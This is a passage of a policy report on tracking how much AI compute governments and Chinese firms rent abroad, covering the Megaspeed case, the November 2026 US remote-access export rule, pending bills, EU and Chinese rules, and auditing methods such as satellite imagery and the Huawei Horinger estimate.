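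An import record also does not prove that a chip is running. Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, a research group, suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported. A letter from Senator Cotton's office cites a report that US officials found chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. The 136,000 units are therefore an upper limit on what Megaspeed could rent out, and Alibaba's share is unknown. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired a law firm to count its chips.

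### Comparing the evidence

| Evidence | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | User's name, chips requested | May never lead to a rental |
| Provider's notice to investors | Number of chips, price, term | Often omits the customer |
| Company register | Owners, directors, pledged assets | Seldom gives a deal's purpose |
| Customs data | Chip model, quantity, arrival date | No information on who uses the chips |
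| Leaked papers | Unpublished orders and deposits | May be incomplete or selective |
| Anonymous source | The missing name or purpose | Readers cannot check it |
| Intelligence | Possibly the use itself | Outsiders rarely see the evidence |

Tenders and notices to investors complement each other because different parties write them. If a public institute seeks 4,000 chips in March and a provider announces an order for 4,000 of the same model in April, the two documents may well describe the same deal. An investigator can then look for an intermediary named in both. A match on the number alone is weak evidence, since buyers often order in round numbers.

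Tenders are likely to be the best starting point for tracing a ministry's compute, because ministries don't file accounts at a company register but the resellers that win their tenders generally do. Attributing any of Megaspeed's chips to the Chinese state would also require a record that connects a public body's work to those machines. None of the registers, customs data or leaked papers in the case contains one.

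Smuggled hardware can be easier to trace than rented compute because investigators can follow its serial numbers. Bloomberg used them to help trace 22 servers from a Singapore cloud company to a facility in Shanghai, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*. A rented chip can stay in the same rack while its users change every week, so its serial number doesn't identify who is using it.

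Officials can demand records that journalists have to find or be given. The Commerce Department opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected a site with Singaporean authorities a month later, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. It did not add Megaspeed and Apex to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, until November 2026. It cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert chips to unauthorised users, Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. The listing does not establish that diversion took place or how much compute Alibaba rented, and Alibaba calls Apex's inclusion an error.

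### The 2026 review of where Chinese firms rent chips

In the summer of 2026, the enforcement arm of BIS, the US export-control office, began to study the rental market as a whole, people familiar with the review told Bloomberg. The Next Web describes two lists officials were compiling, one of countries through which smugglers move restricted chips to China and one of countries where Chinese companies use such chips remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement office because remote use was legal. Officials also wanted to know whether existing rules could address remote use, according to World Journal's *被中AI嚇到 美要查中企透過雲端租用輝達晶片 堵管制漏洞*.

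The immediate cause was Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that came close to the best American systems on benchmarks. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot in July of training the model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. He had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department, which began its review a few days later. Because he did not name the Thai company, outsiders could not look up its owners or imports. The claim may rest on good intelligence, but outsiders cannot use it to measure how much compute Moonshot used.

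The reviewers faced much the same difficulty as journalists because companies that buy Nvidia chips rarely name their Chinese customers, though some operators will discuss the market in general. Singapore-based data-centre companies told the Financial Times that Chinese demand had grown since April 2025, when Washington tightened its chip embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*. Interviews like these can help investigators choose which countries' customs data and company registers to search first.

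The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. That share includes private companies as well as any state users.

It is unclear how much the review influenced the November rule, which the Commerce Department says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. The rule imposes extra licensing on Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but BIS chose them because of the risk that chips would be illegally diverted to China, which is the subject of the first list. BIS could have chosen all five without knowing how much compute Chinese firms rent there.

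## Laws that make providers identify customers and report

Reporters had to piece together the overseas rentals of Nvidia chips from registers, tenders and leaks because no law made the companies report them. The United States has tried several times to require such reports. Three attempts lapsed, but a rule on remote access to AI chips has been in force since November 19, 2026.

Most laws that make providers identify customers and report would not reveal what a government buys from providers in its own country, which is the most useful test of such laws for tracking the government's compute. Their drafters were looking for foreign customers, but a few of the laws would produce records that an auditor could use for other purposes.

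### Three attempts that lapsed

| Measure | What it would have reported | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties in the AI executive order of October 2023 | Large training runs, and the location and power of large clusters | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| Customer-identification rule for cloud providers, proposed in January 2024 | Foreign customers who trained large AI models on US clouds | The Commerce Department never issued a final version |
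| AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 | Large shipments of AI chips to most of the world, through licence applications | BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and removed it in November 2026 |

The executive order came closest to passing the test. Any organisation with a large enough cluster would have had to report the cluster's location and computing power to the federal government. This included clusters inside the United States, which export rules don't cover. But the report would not have shown which customers used the machines. The interim threshold was also high, at 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, or about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. The Energy Department's Lux, with about 4,030 chips, would have been too small to report.

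Under the customer-identification rule, US companies that sell cloud infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, would have had to verify who their foreign customers were. The companies would have kept most of this information themselves, but they would have reported to the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Those reports might have exposed a foreign ministry's use of an American cloud, but they would not have covered US agencies, which are not foreign customers.

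The Diffusion Rule covered exports, so it would have missed chips that a US provider installed in the United States and rented to a US agency. When a foreign government rented exported chips from a local provider, BIS would have learned that the chips were going to the provider, but not who rented them afterwards. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, and BIS dropped it that same week.

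### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains the full text of the current rule. It refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, following an executive order, so a search for "artificial intelligence" will miss most of the relevant passages. The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing chip restrictions, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

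The main requirement is a licence to supply advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre that gives, or will give, a covered company access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Anyone who re-exports these items or transfers them within a foreign country also needs the licence. The requirement applies only if the supplier knows about the use, but "knowledge" includes being aware that the use is highly probable. BIS decides applications case by case, and the usual exceptions to export licensing are not available.

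The rule covers a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran, Cambodia, Iraq and Zimbabwe. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

The rule also covers some customers of a data centre's customers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), a data centre may need a licence if its customer is from an unrestricted country but trains models for a covered company, helps to train them or merely provides models to it. If a Singapore start-up rents 1,000 B200s to run a chatbot for thousands of businesses, a few of them Chinese, the same chips serve every business. It isn't clear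 how much of the chips' TPP the Chinese customers then have "access" to.

**Linked data centres.** The rule adds up a customer's capacity across data centres whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system, so a provider can't stay below the threshold by splitting the customer's chips between such sites. Large cloud companies connect many of their sites in roughly this way. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear whether a provider must also add up the capacity it gives to separate covered customers. For example, if five unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 B200s, each has 3.6 million TPP, but together they have 18 million.

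**Customer checks.** The know-your-customer information that a supplier obtains from a data centre must show whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses or is unable to provide enough information, that is a warning sign, and the supplier is presumed to know about a prohibited use unless it resolves the problem before shipping.

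The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre in Norway buys chips for local customers and later rents a large number of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer. Whoever has the chips at that point needs a licence, even if someone else imported them. Suppliers who ship without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement.

**The 90-day period.** A data centre that was already supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence by February 17, 2027 to continue doing so. Applying by that date is not enough.

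Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. They don't need one if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but they must report each of these transactions to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report must name the parties, their ultimate parents and any additional end users, and give the destination, product, quantity and TPP, according to the National Law Review.

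**Recommender systems.** The data-centre control doesn't apply to computing used only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that ranks an online shop's products. A system that generates new text, images or code doesn't qualify. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much aggregate TPP the customer gets and what checks were done. Katten point out that the rule's preamble contradicts this exemption, because it gives data centres that serve recommender systems only 90 days before they too need a licence. They advise companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

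### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts BIS's threshold into a number of chips, which BIS itself didn't do. The last two columns below extend that calculation, using EconoTimes' rental prices from late November 2026 and assuming the chips run 16-bit training all year at 40 percent utilisation.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Rent for a year | Training compute in a year |
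|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | $20 million | 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 | $46 million | 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | $28 million | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | $21 million | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

A customer with this much capacity would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is well below what a company needs to train a leading model. The threshold is also less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy every year without a licence.

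The B300 reaches the threshold with a third less training compute than the B200 because its higher TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which matters more for running models than for training them. A threshold meant to limit training would therefore be somewhat stricter on the B300 than the regulator intended.

### What the rule would reveal about governments

The rule doesn't cover a US agency's purchases from a US provider, because the chips haven't left the country and the agency isn't a covered company. Whether it covers other governments' purchases depends on where the chips are and who rents them.

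| Government customer | Where the chips are | What BIS might learn |
|---|---|---|
| US agency | United States | Nothing |
| US agency | Singapore, in a US company's data centre | Number of chips delivered, and the agency's name if the supplier lists it as an end user |
| Malaysian ministry | Malaysia, in a local company's data centre | Number of chips the company wants to import, from its supplier's licence application |
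| Chinese ministry | China | Nothing |
| Chinese ministry | Malaysia | Possibly the ministry's name and the capacity it uses |

Even the last row is uncertain, since the rule mostly refers to "companies" and a ministry isn't a company. One passage of the preamble uses "entity" instead, which would be broad enough to include a ministry. BIS would presumably treat a Chinese ministry as covered, but a data centre that wanted the contract could argue otherwise.

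The rule's most useful product may be a record that nobody has to send to BIS. To check whether any covered customer exceeds the threshold, an operator has to know how much capacity it gives each customer group across its linked data centres, and Katten recommend that operators track this. The record will probably list a local ministry's capacity in TPP alongside that of private customers. An auditor with a right to the provider's records could request that figure instead of estimating capacity from prices. Some operators may also move covered customers to separate machines, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests they consider, which would make those customers' compute easier to count than a share of a common pool.

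Outsiders will see little of what BIS receives, because US law generally keeps export licensing information confidential. BIS can also tell a company that it needs a licence without announcing this publicly. But Congress can obtain licensing records and sometimes publishes them. On November 19, 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of the Commerce Department's licences for sales to China. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11 the department had authorised almost 880,000 AMD and Nvidia chips, including 150,000 for Tencent. None of the chips had shipped by then, so an estimate of compute that included them would have been too high by the full amount.

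### The dispute over legal authority

Until November, lawyers generally told cloud companies that renting out chips was legal wherever the customer was. They relied on a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS repeated this position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

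The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now maintains that many of these rentals have needed a licence since 2023. It cites its October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which restricted exports of AI chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS considers chips to be "for" a Chinese company if that company buys them or remotely uses more than 50 percent of the data centre's computing power. It recommends that companies that broke this rule report themselves.

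The 50 percent test and the new threshold cover different arrangements. If a Chinese company rents all 300 B200s in a small data centre, it gets 10.8 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but the 2023 rule, as BIS interprets it, still applies because the company is the sole user. If the company rents 4,000 of the 10,000 B200s in a large data centre, it has 40 percent of the computing power, so only the new threshold covers it.

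There is evidence against the claim that the 2023 rule covered remote access. The National Law Review points out that the rule did not expressly mention computing as a service. BIS supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over remote access, and WilmerHale infer that BIS thought it needed a new law. The bill's sponsors thought so too. In a House debate in January 2026, more than two years after the rule, Representative Lawler complained that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

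None of this is conclusive, because a court would start with the wording of the 2023 rule and give little weight to legislators' later opinions about it. BIS guidance from May 2026 also confirmed that the rule's licence requirement still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). That guidance concerned which companies count as Chinese, so it doesn't settle whether renting counts as exporting. Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable", which seems fair.

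BIS has a better case for the new requirement, because it can argue that it is still regulating chips and has only added a condition on their use, as it has long done for goods that could go into weapons. The export control statute defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. A data centre that starts renting its chips to a Chinese company has arguably changed their end use, even though the chips stay in the same rack. WilmerHale counters that the rule in effect regulates a service one foreign company provides to another, and that it's unclear whether Congress gave BIS that power.

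The courts may not settle this soon, because the statute exempts BIS's decisions from most of the usual grounds for suing a federal agency. The first real test could come when BIS tries to punish a company. Until then, companies that accept BIS's view of 2023 may disclose years of rentals in detail, but those that reject it have good reason not to, so a small number of disclosures won't show that few companies rented out chips.

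### Objections from industry and abroad

Companies and their lawyers complain most about uncertainty. The rule gives existing data centres 90 days to get a licence for a "significant volume" of computing but doesn't define the phrase. WilmerHale think BIS probably means the 12 million TPP threshold. BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027 and could clarify the phrase, but the rule applies in the meantime, and the licence deadline is only four weeks after comments close.

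A related objection is that the threshold is too low to matter for security. Five Nvidia racks with 72 B200s each are enough to exceed it, and nobody trains a leading model on five racks. But BIS has said it is also concerned about running advanced models, and a low threshold makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from many small rentals, provided BIS adds those rentals together. A customer that rents 300 B200s from each of ten unconnected providers has 108 million TPP in total and seems to stay within the new threshold at each one.

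Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had also described chip tracking as untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to install its software for locating chips. This weakens the objection to location tracking, but the software doesn't identify who is renting the chips.

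US partners joined the industry in protesting against the Diffusion Rule, and the new rule gives some of them new reason to object. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import with a monthly report. BIS justifies this by the risk of diversion, and it will take account of each country's own export controls. Treating American companies differently is somewhat reasonable, since US authorities can punish them more easily. The data-centre control also has no exception for American operators, so the American competitor can't freely rent large clusters to Chinese customers either.

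Governments may object more strongly to the rule's reach. It applies to data centres on their territory that had no part in importing the chips, and BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. The operator must also give an American supplier information about its customers, though it can limit the intrusion by describing its checks and the ownership they found instead of handing over usage records. A ministry that secretly rents from a local provider still has reason to worry, because the provider may have to explain to a foreign company why one large customer has no visible owner.

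### Bills before Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would remove most doubt about BIS's authority. It adds "remote access" to the export control statute as an activity separate from exporting and transferring goods, and lets the Commerce Department require licences for it where it finds a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

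The bill would close a gap in the November rule by covering access by a "foreign person" to chips anywhere, including inside the United States. US export rules count foreign governments as foreign persons, so the bill would apply to a ministry whether or not it counts as a company. US agencies are not foreign persons, so the bill would reveal nothing about their purchases. It would also extend the statute's confidentiality provision to information about remote access, so the public would see no more of the new licences than of the existing ones.

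The Cloud Security Act is narrower. Representatives Gottheimer and Moolenaar introduced it on June 26, 2026 (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, 2026). Existing law restricts what providers may disclose to the government about their customers, and the bill would let them report suspected misuse by customers connected to US adversaries. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), from the news agency IANS, describes this reporting as voluntary, although Moolenaar spoke of requiring providers to verify their users' identities. A voluntary system would at best produce scattered reports about such customers. The existing restrictions don't prevent counting a US agency's own compute, because the agency, as the customer, can consent to the disclosure of its records.

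Provisions on remote access may instead become law through the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. On December 3, 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include two relevant bills in it. The AI Overwatch Act includes limits on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of exported chips. Both bills could help show where chips are outside the United States, but they do not address a government's use of its own country's clouds.

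Bills to regulate the most advanced AI models instead place duties on the companies that develop them. Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set minimum federal safeguards, and its outline came out on November 19, according to Kasanmascheff (2026) in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Lau and colleagues add that it would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes two other proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

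None of these three appears to require anyone to count the compute that public bodies rent. Evaluators inside a company might see that a government was one of its largest customers, but their job would be to examine the models. The bills could reveal more if an agency trained an advanced model itself and Congress treated the agency as a developer. Most agencies use models that companies have already trained, so a report on the training would not cover an agency's share of the chips that run them.

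### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model's training has used, or is certain to use, more than 10^25 FLOP. A customer at the US threshold of 12 million TPP would take a little over a year to reach that total on H100s or B200s. Developers must also record training compute in technical documents, which the Commission's AI Office can request.

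These duties apply to model developers, which can include public authorities. If a national laboratory trained a large model on a rented European cluster and released it, the Commission would learn about the model and could find out how much compute its training used. But a ministry that rented the same cluster for several years to run someone else's model would not have to notify the Commission. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and these may be the systems for which a legislature has the most trouble getting figures by other means.

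The Act will also require public authorities to register certain high-risk AI systems they use, such as some systems for deciding who gets benefits. This should help investigators find uses of AI that never appeared in a contract description. The entries identify the authority and the system and summarise its effects on people's rights, but they don't include chip-hours. Separate EU rules require operators of larger data centres to report their energy use each year, except for sites that serve only defence and civil protection. These figures aren't broken down by customer.

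China's published rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must file information about their algorithms and pass a security assessment. These requirements don't apply to a ministry that rents chips for an internal system, because it offers no public service. But Chinese cloud companies verify their customers' identities, and Chinese law obliges network operators to assist the police and security services, so the state can probably find out what any public body rents. Outsiders don't have that access and will learn more from the tenders that universities and army units publish.

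A Chinese project could eventually make it easier to count the compute that government bodies rent. In May 2025 the industry ministry issued an action plan for connecting the country's computing centres, with standard identifiers for computing resources so that customers can find and use spare capacity anywhere. Any ministry's rentals on such a network would at least be in common units. However, the plan is meant to create a market, and it gives nobody outside the system a right to see the transactions.

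### How a law could cover government customers

Different measures already contain the parts of a law that would pass the test. The 2023 executive order covered machines inside the country. The November rule measures capacity by customer and adds up linked data centres. A legislature could combine the two by requiring providers to report each quarter how much TPP they made available to each public body and how many chip-hours that body used. The reports would have to include donated credits, and resellers would have to pass on the name of the real customer.

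The threshold would need the same protection against splitting that the November rule applies to companies. If 20 bureaus of one department each rented 100 B200s, each bureau would have 3.6 million TPP and fall below a reporting threshold of 12 million, although the department would have 72 million. Counting the bureaus' compute together under the department, as the rule counts subsidiaries under their ultimate parent, would solve this.

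The reports should go to an auditor that answers to the legislature, because the ministry that regulates cloud companies may be one of their largest customers. In the United States, Congress could get most of this information without regulating the cloud industry, by making the reports a condition of federal cloud contracts. This would work because the agency, as the customer, can agree to the disclosure when it signs.

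## Checking reports against chips, power and buildings

Even if a law required cloud providers to report the compute they supply to each public body, a provider could leave a customer out, and an auditor with only the provider's records would struggle to notice. Evidence from other sources can help, such as chip makers' sales, photographs of the data center, its electricity use, or accounts from people who work there.

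| Check | What it measures | Error | Cost | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chips each company owns | Owners of about a fifth of chips unclear | Researchers' time | None |
| Chip registry | Owner and location of each chip | Small for new chips, large for old ones | Moderate, shared by many sites | Chip makers and owners, or a law |
| Satellite images | Buildings and cooling equipment | Power usually within a factor of 1.4; small sites missed | Hundreds to thousands of dollars per image | None |
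| Electricity records | Power a site draws from the grid | Small for power, larger for chips | Low if the utility already meters the site | Utility or its government |
| Inspection | Chips present on the day | Small | Inspectors' time | Operator and host government |
| Sensors near chips | Chip-hours or FLOP | Unproven | Possibly one device per chip | Operator and host government |
| Signals from chips | Location, or the work done | Potentially the smallest | New chips or software | Chip maker and owner |
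| Insiders | Anything they know, including the user's name | Impossible to give as a percentage | Low | None for a tip; operator for interviews |

Researchers usually express such estimates in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with an H100's. One H100-equivalent is about 15,832 TPP.

### Counting chips from sales

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so their sales are a good place to start. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them and attributed 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

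Counting chips by owner does little to reveal the compute that governments rent. If a ministry rents 5,000 chips from Microsoft, the count will correctly list them as Microsoft's, and nothing about them will look odd.

A registry would record where each chip is, from the factory onwards. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips because they expect rogue data centres to be difficult to find. But a new registry would have to trace millions of chips that companies have already sold, and it would identify tenants only if owners had to update it whenever they rented chips out.

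Analysts can also use sales figures to estimate a country's total compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives independent estimates for China by two writers. One added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and access to Western clouds, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated how much compute Chinese chatbots, surveillance, model training and other uses would need, and got 2.8 million.

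The two estimates match closely, but the second depends heavily on an uncertain assumption. Its writer calculated a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents, then estimated the total by assuming that 20 percent of all China's chips were working at any moment. The writer considered 10 to 30 percent plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. The writer also warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

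### Satellite images and electricity

An AI data centre produces so much heat that its cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Rows of backup generators and a nearby substation also help to distinguish it from a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out how to get from cooling equipment to chips:

- IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
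- Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and networks)

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting, and the second overhead accounts for the other electronics each AI chip needs.

The method can be very accurate. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers on a Google building in Omaha and estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI now estimates that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

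That figure applies only to sites Epoch AI has found. In December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Many of the missing sites are probably smaller than 100 MW. Some standard Amazon buildings are hard to assess because they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling equipment outside.

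Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical limit for detecting data centres by satellite at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site a tenth that size can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container. They cite a test in which image-recognition software detected every data centre above 10 MW and none of the smaller ones, though there were only four of those. A customer at the new US licensing threshold, with about 758 H100s, would need less than 1 MW, so satellite images would be of little use for enforcing the threshold.

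Satellite images are useful for checking developers' announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with press releases from its developer, Khazna. Khazna announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows that builders had not finished the foundations. Khazna first promised to open the 100 MW site by September 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase. A tracker who believed the first date would have counted the site's compute more than a year too early.

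Electricity meters measure power far more accurately than satellite images, but an outsider needs the utility's help to read them. Data centres stand out because they use a lot of power at a nearly constant rate day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and cold stores. A grid meter also misses any electricity that a site generates for itself. At xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although the company's permits covered only 15.

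### A worked case: Huawei's data centre at Horinger

In November 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of the compute at one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, describe most of the method, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* adds details for each building. The estimate has six steps:

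1. **Find the AI buildings.** The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone have few cooling towers, so Epoch AI excluded them. That left four apparently finished buildings.
2. **Estimate their power.** The type, size and number of cooling units implied 286 MW of IT power.
3. **Check which buildings are running.** One image showed water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the tower fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades are moving. By August 2026 three of the four buildings were running, and Epoch AI expected the fourth to start in December.
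4. **Allow for empty racks.** Epoch AI assumed that about 76 percent of the racks were in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district. This reduced the IT power of the three running buildings to 170 MW.
5. **Infer the chips.** Huawei's estimated chip sales, with a four-month delay between sale and use, suggested about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
6. **Convert to a common unit.** A 910C is equal to about 0.76 of an H100 (the match with the rack figure is a coincidence). The total came to 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.3 billion TPP.

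The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so the top is almost four times the bottom. The estimate depends heavily on the figure for empty racks, which covers a whole district rather than just Huawei's three buildings. If Huawei had filled every rack in those buildings, the estimate would rise to about 107,000.

The choice of chips is also an inference, because satellite images can't show what is inside a server. Epoch AI checked that the answer was possible. It estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have needed about 11 percent of them. This check rules out an absurdly high figure but doesn't show that Huawei sent those chips to Horinger.

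Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI checked its power figure of 286 MW against the capacities of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW), which are both reasonably close. But the substation and generators also have to run the cooling equipment, so if those are their full ratings, the IT power is probably somewhat below 286 MW.

Epoch AI's cost estimate of $6.4 billion doesn't provide a further check. Its standard method multiplies IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, which gives almost exactly that amount for 170 MW, so the estimate adds no information about what Huawei spent. An auditor who found $6.4 billion of contracts for the site would have new evidence.

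### Finding the users

Cottier and Bye write that the campus probably serves "a diverse set of end users". Their evidence can't show whether Chinese ministries use a third of it or none.

The same problem arises at sites that researchers know much better. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner and Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre with the gas turbines. A satellite image would look the same whichever company was using the chips. Epoch AI acknowledges that even with a perfect analysis of a building, it sometimes can't tell who is using the site or how much of it they use, because rental deals are often secret.

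Location is also a poor guide to who uses a machine, because customers can use many machines through cloud services (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore separates the compute a company uses from the compute it owns.

Physical evidence can still help check a customer list supplied by someone else. If the listed customers account for far fewer chips than the building holds, the list may be incomplete.

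### Reconciling a building with its customers

Suppose a provider gives an auditor a list of customers who together rent 92,000 chips in one data centre. The auditor's power data suggest that the building holds 100,000 chips, give or take 15,000. In fact it holds 97,000, because the provider has left out a defence ministry that rents 5,000. (All these figures are invented.)

The auditor sees a gap of 8,000 chips. But the power data are consistent with anywhere from 85,000 to 115,000 chips in the building, so between zero and 23,000 could be missing. The auditor has no grounds to accuse the provider, and the ministry's account stays hidden.

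Suppose the auditor investigates only when the gap is too large for measurement error to explain. With a margin of 5,000 chips, the auditor would investigate the ministry's account only about half the time, since the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. With a margin of just under 2,500, the auditor would always investigate, because even an estimate that was 2,500 too low, at 94,500, would leave a gap of 2,500, which is larger than the margin. To catch the ministry every time, the margin therefore has to fall from 15 percent to less than 2.5 percent.

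Errors in the customer list make this harder. If the list is uncertain by 2,000 chips, and its error is unrelated to the error in the power estimate, the power estimate has to be accurate to within 1,500 chips to keep the combined margin at 2,500 (the square root of 2,000² + 1,500²).

Satellite images are far too imprecise to reveal a single ministry's computing use unless that use is enormous. With an error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction, a building with 100,000 chips could be estimated to hold anywhere from 71,000 to 140,000. The images could still expose a provider that left half its customers out of its reports.

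The auditor may do better by watching for changes. Much of the error comes from not knowing how much power each chip uses, and that error stays roughly the same from month to month. If a building's power use suddenly rises by 5 percent while the customer list stays the same, the auditor can ask why without knowing the exact number of chips. An existing customer may have started a more demanding job, so the auditor would next check the provider's usage records.

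A provider can also explain away a real gap by describing all 8,000 missing chips as spare or broken, so the auditor should ask for a list of idle chips by serial number and check some in person.

Reconciliation fails if the ministry rents through a reseller. The provider can truthfully list the reseller as the customer for 5,000 chips, and the list will match the chips in the building without naming the ministry.

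### Inspections, sensors and signals from chips

An inspector inside the building can count racks instead of estimating them from cooling towers. This gives a nearly exact number of chips for the day of the visit, which removes most of the error in the example. The inspection requires consent from the operator and usually from the host government, and the provider could assign the chips to different customers the next day.

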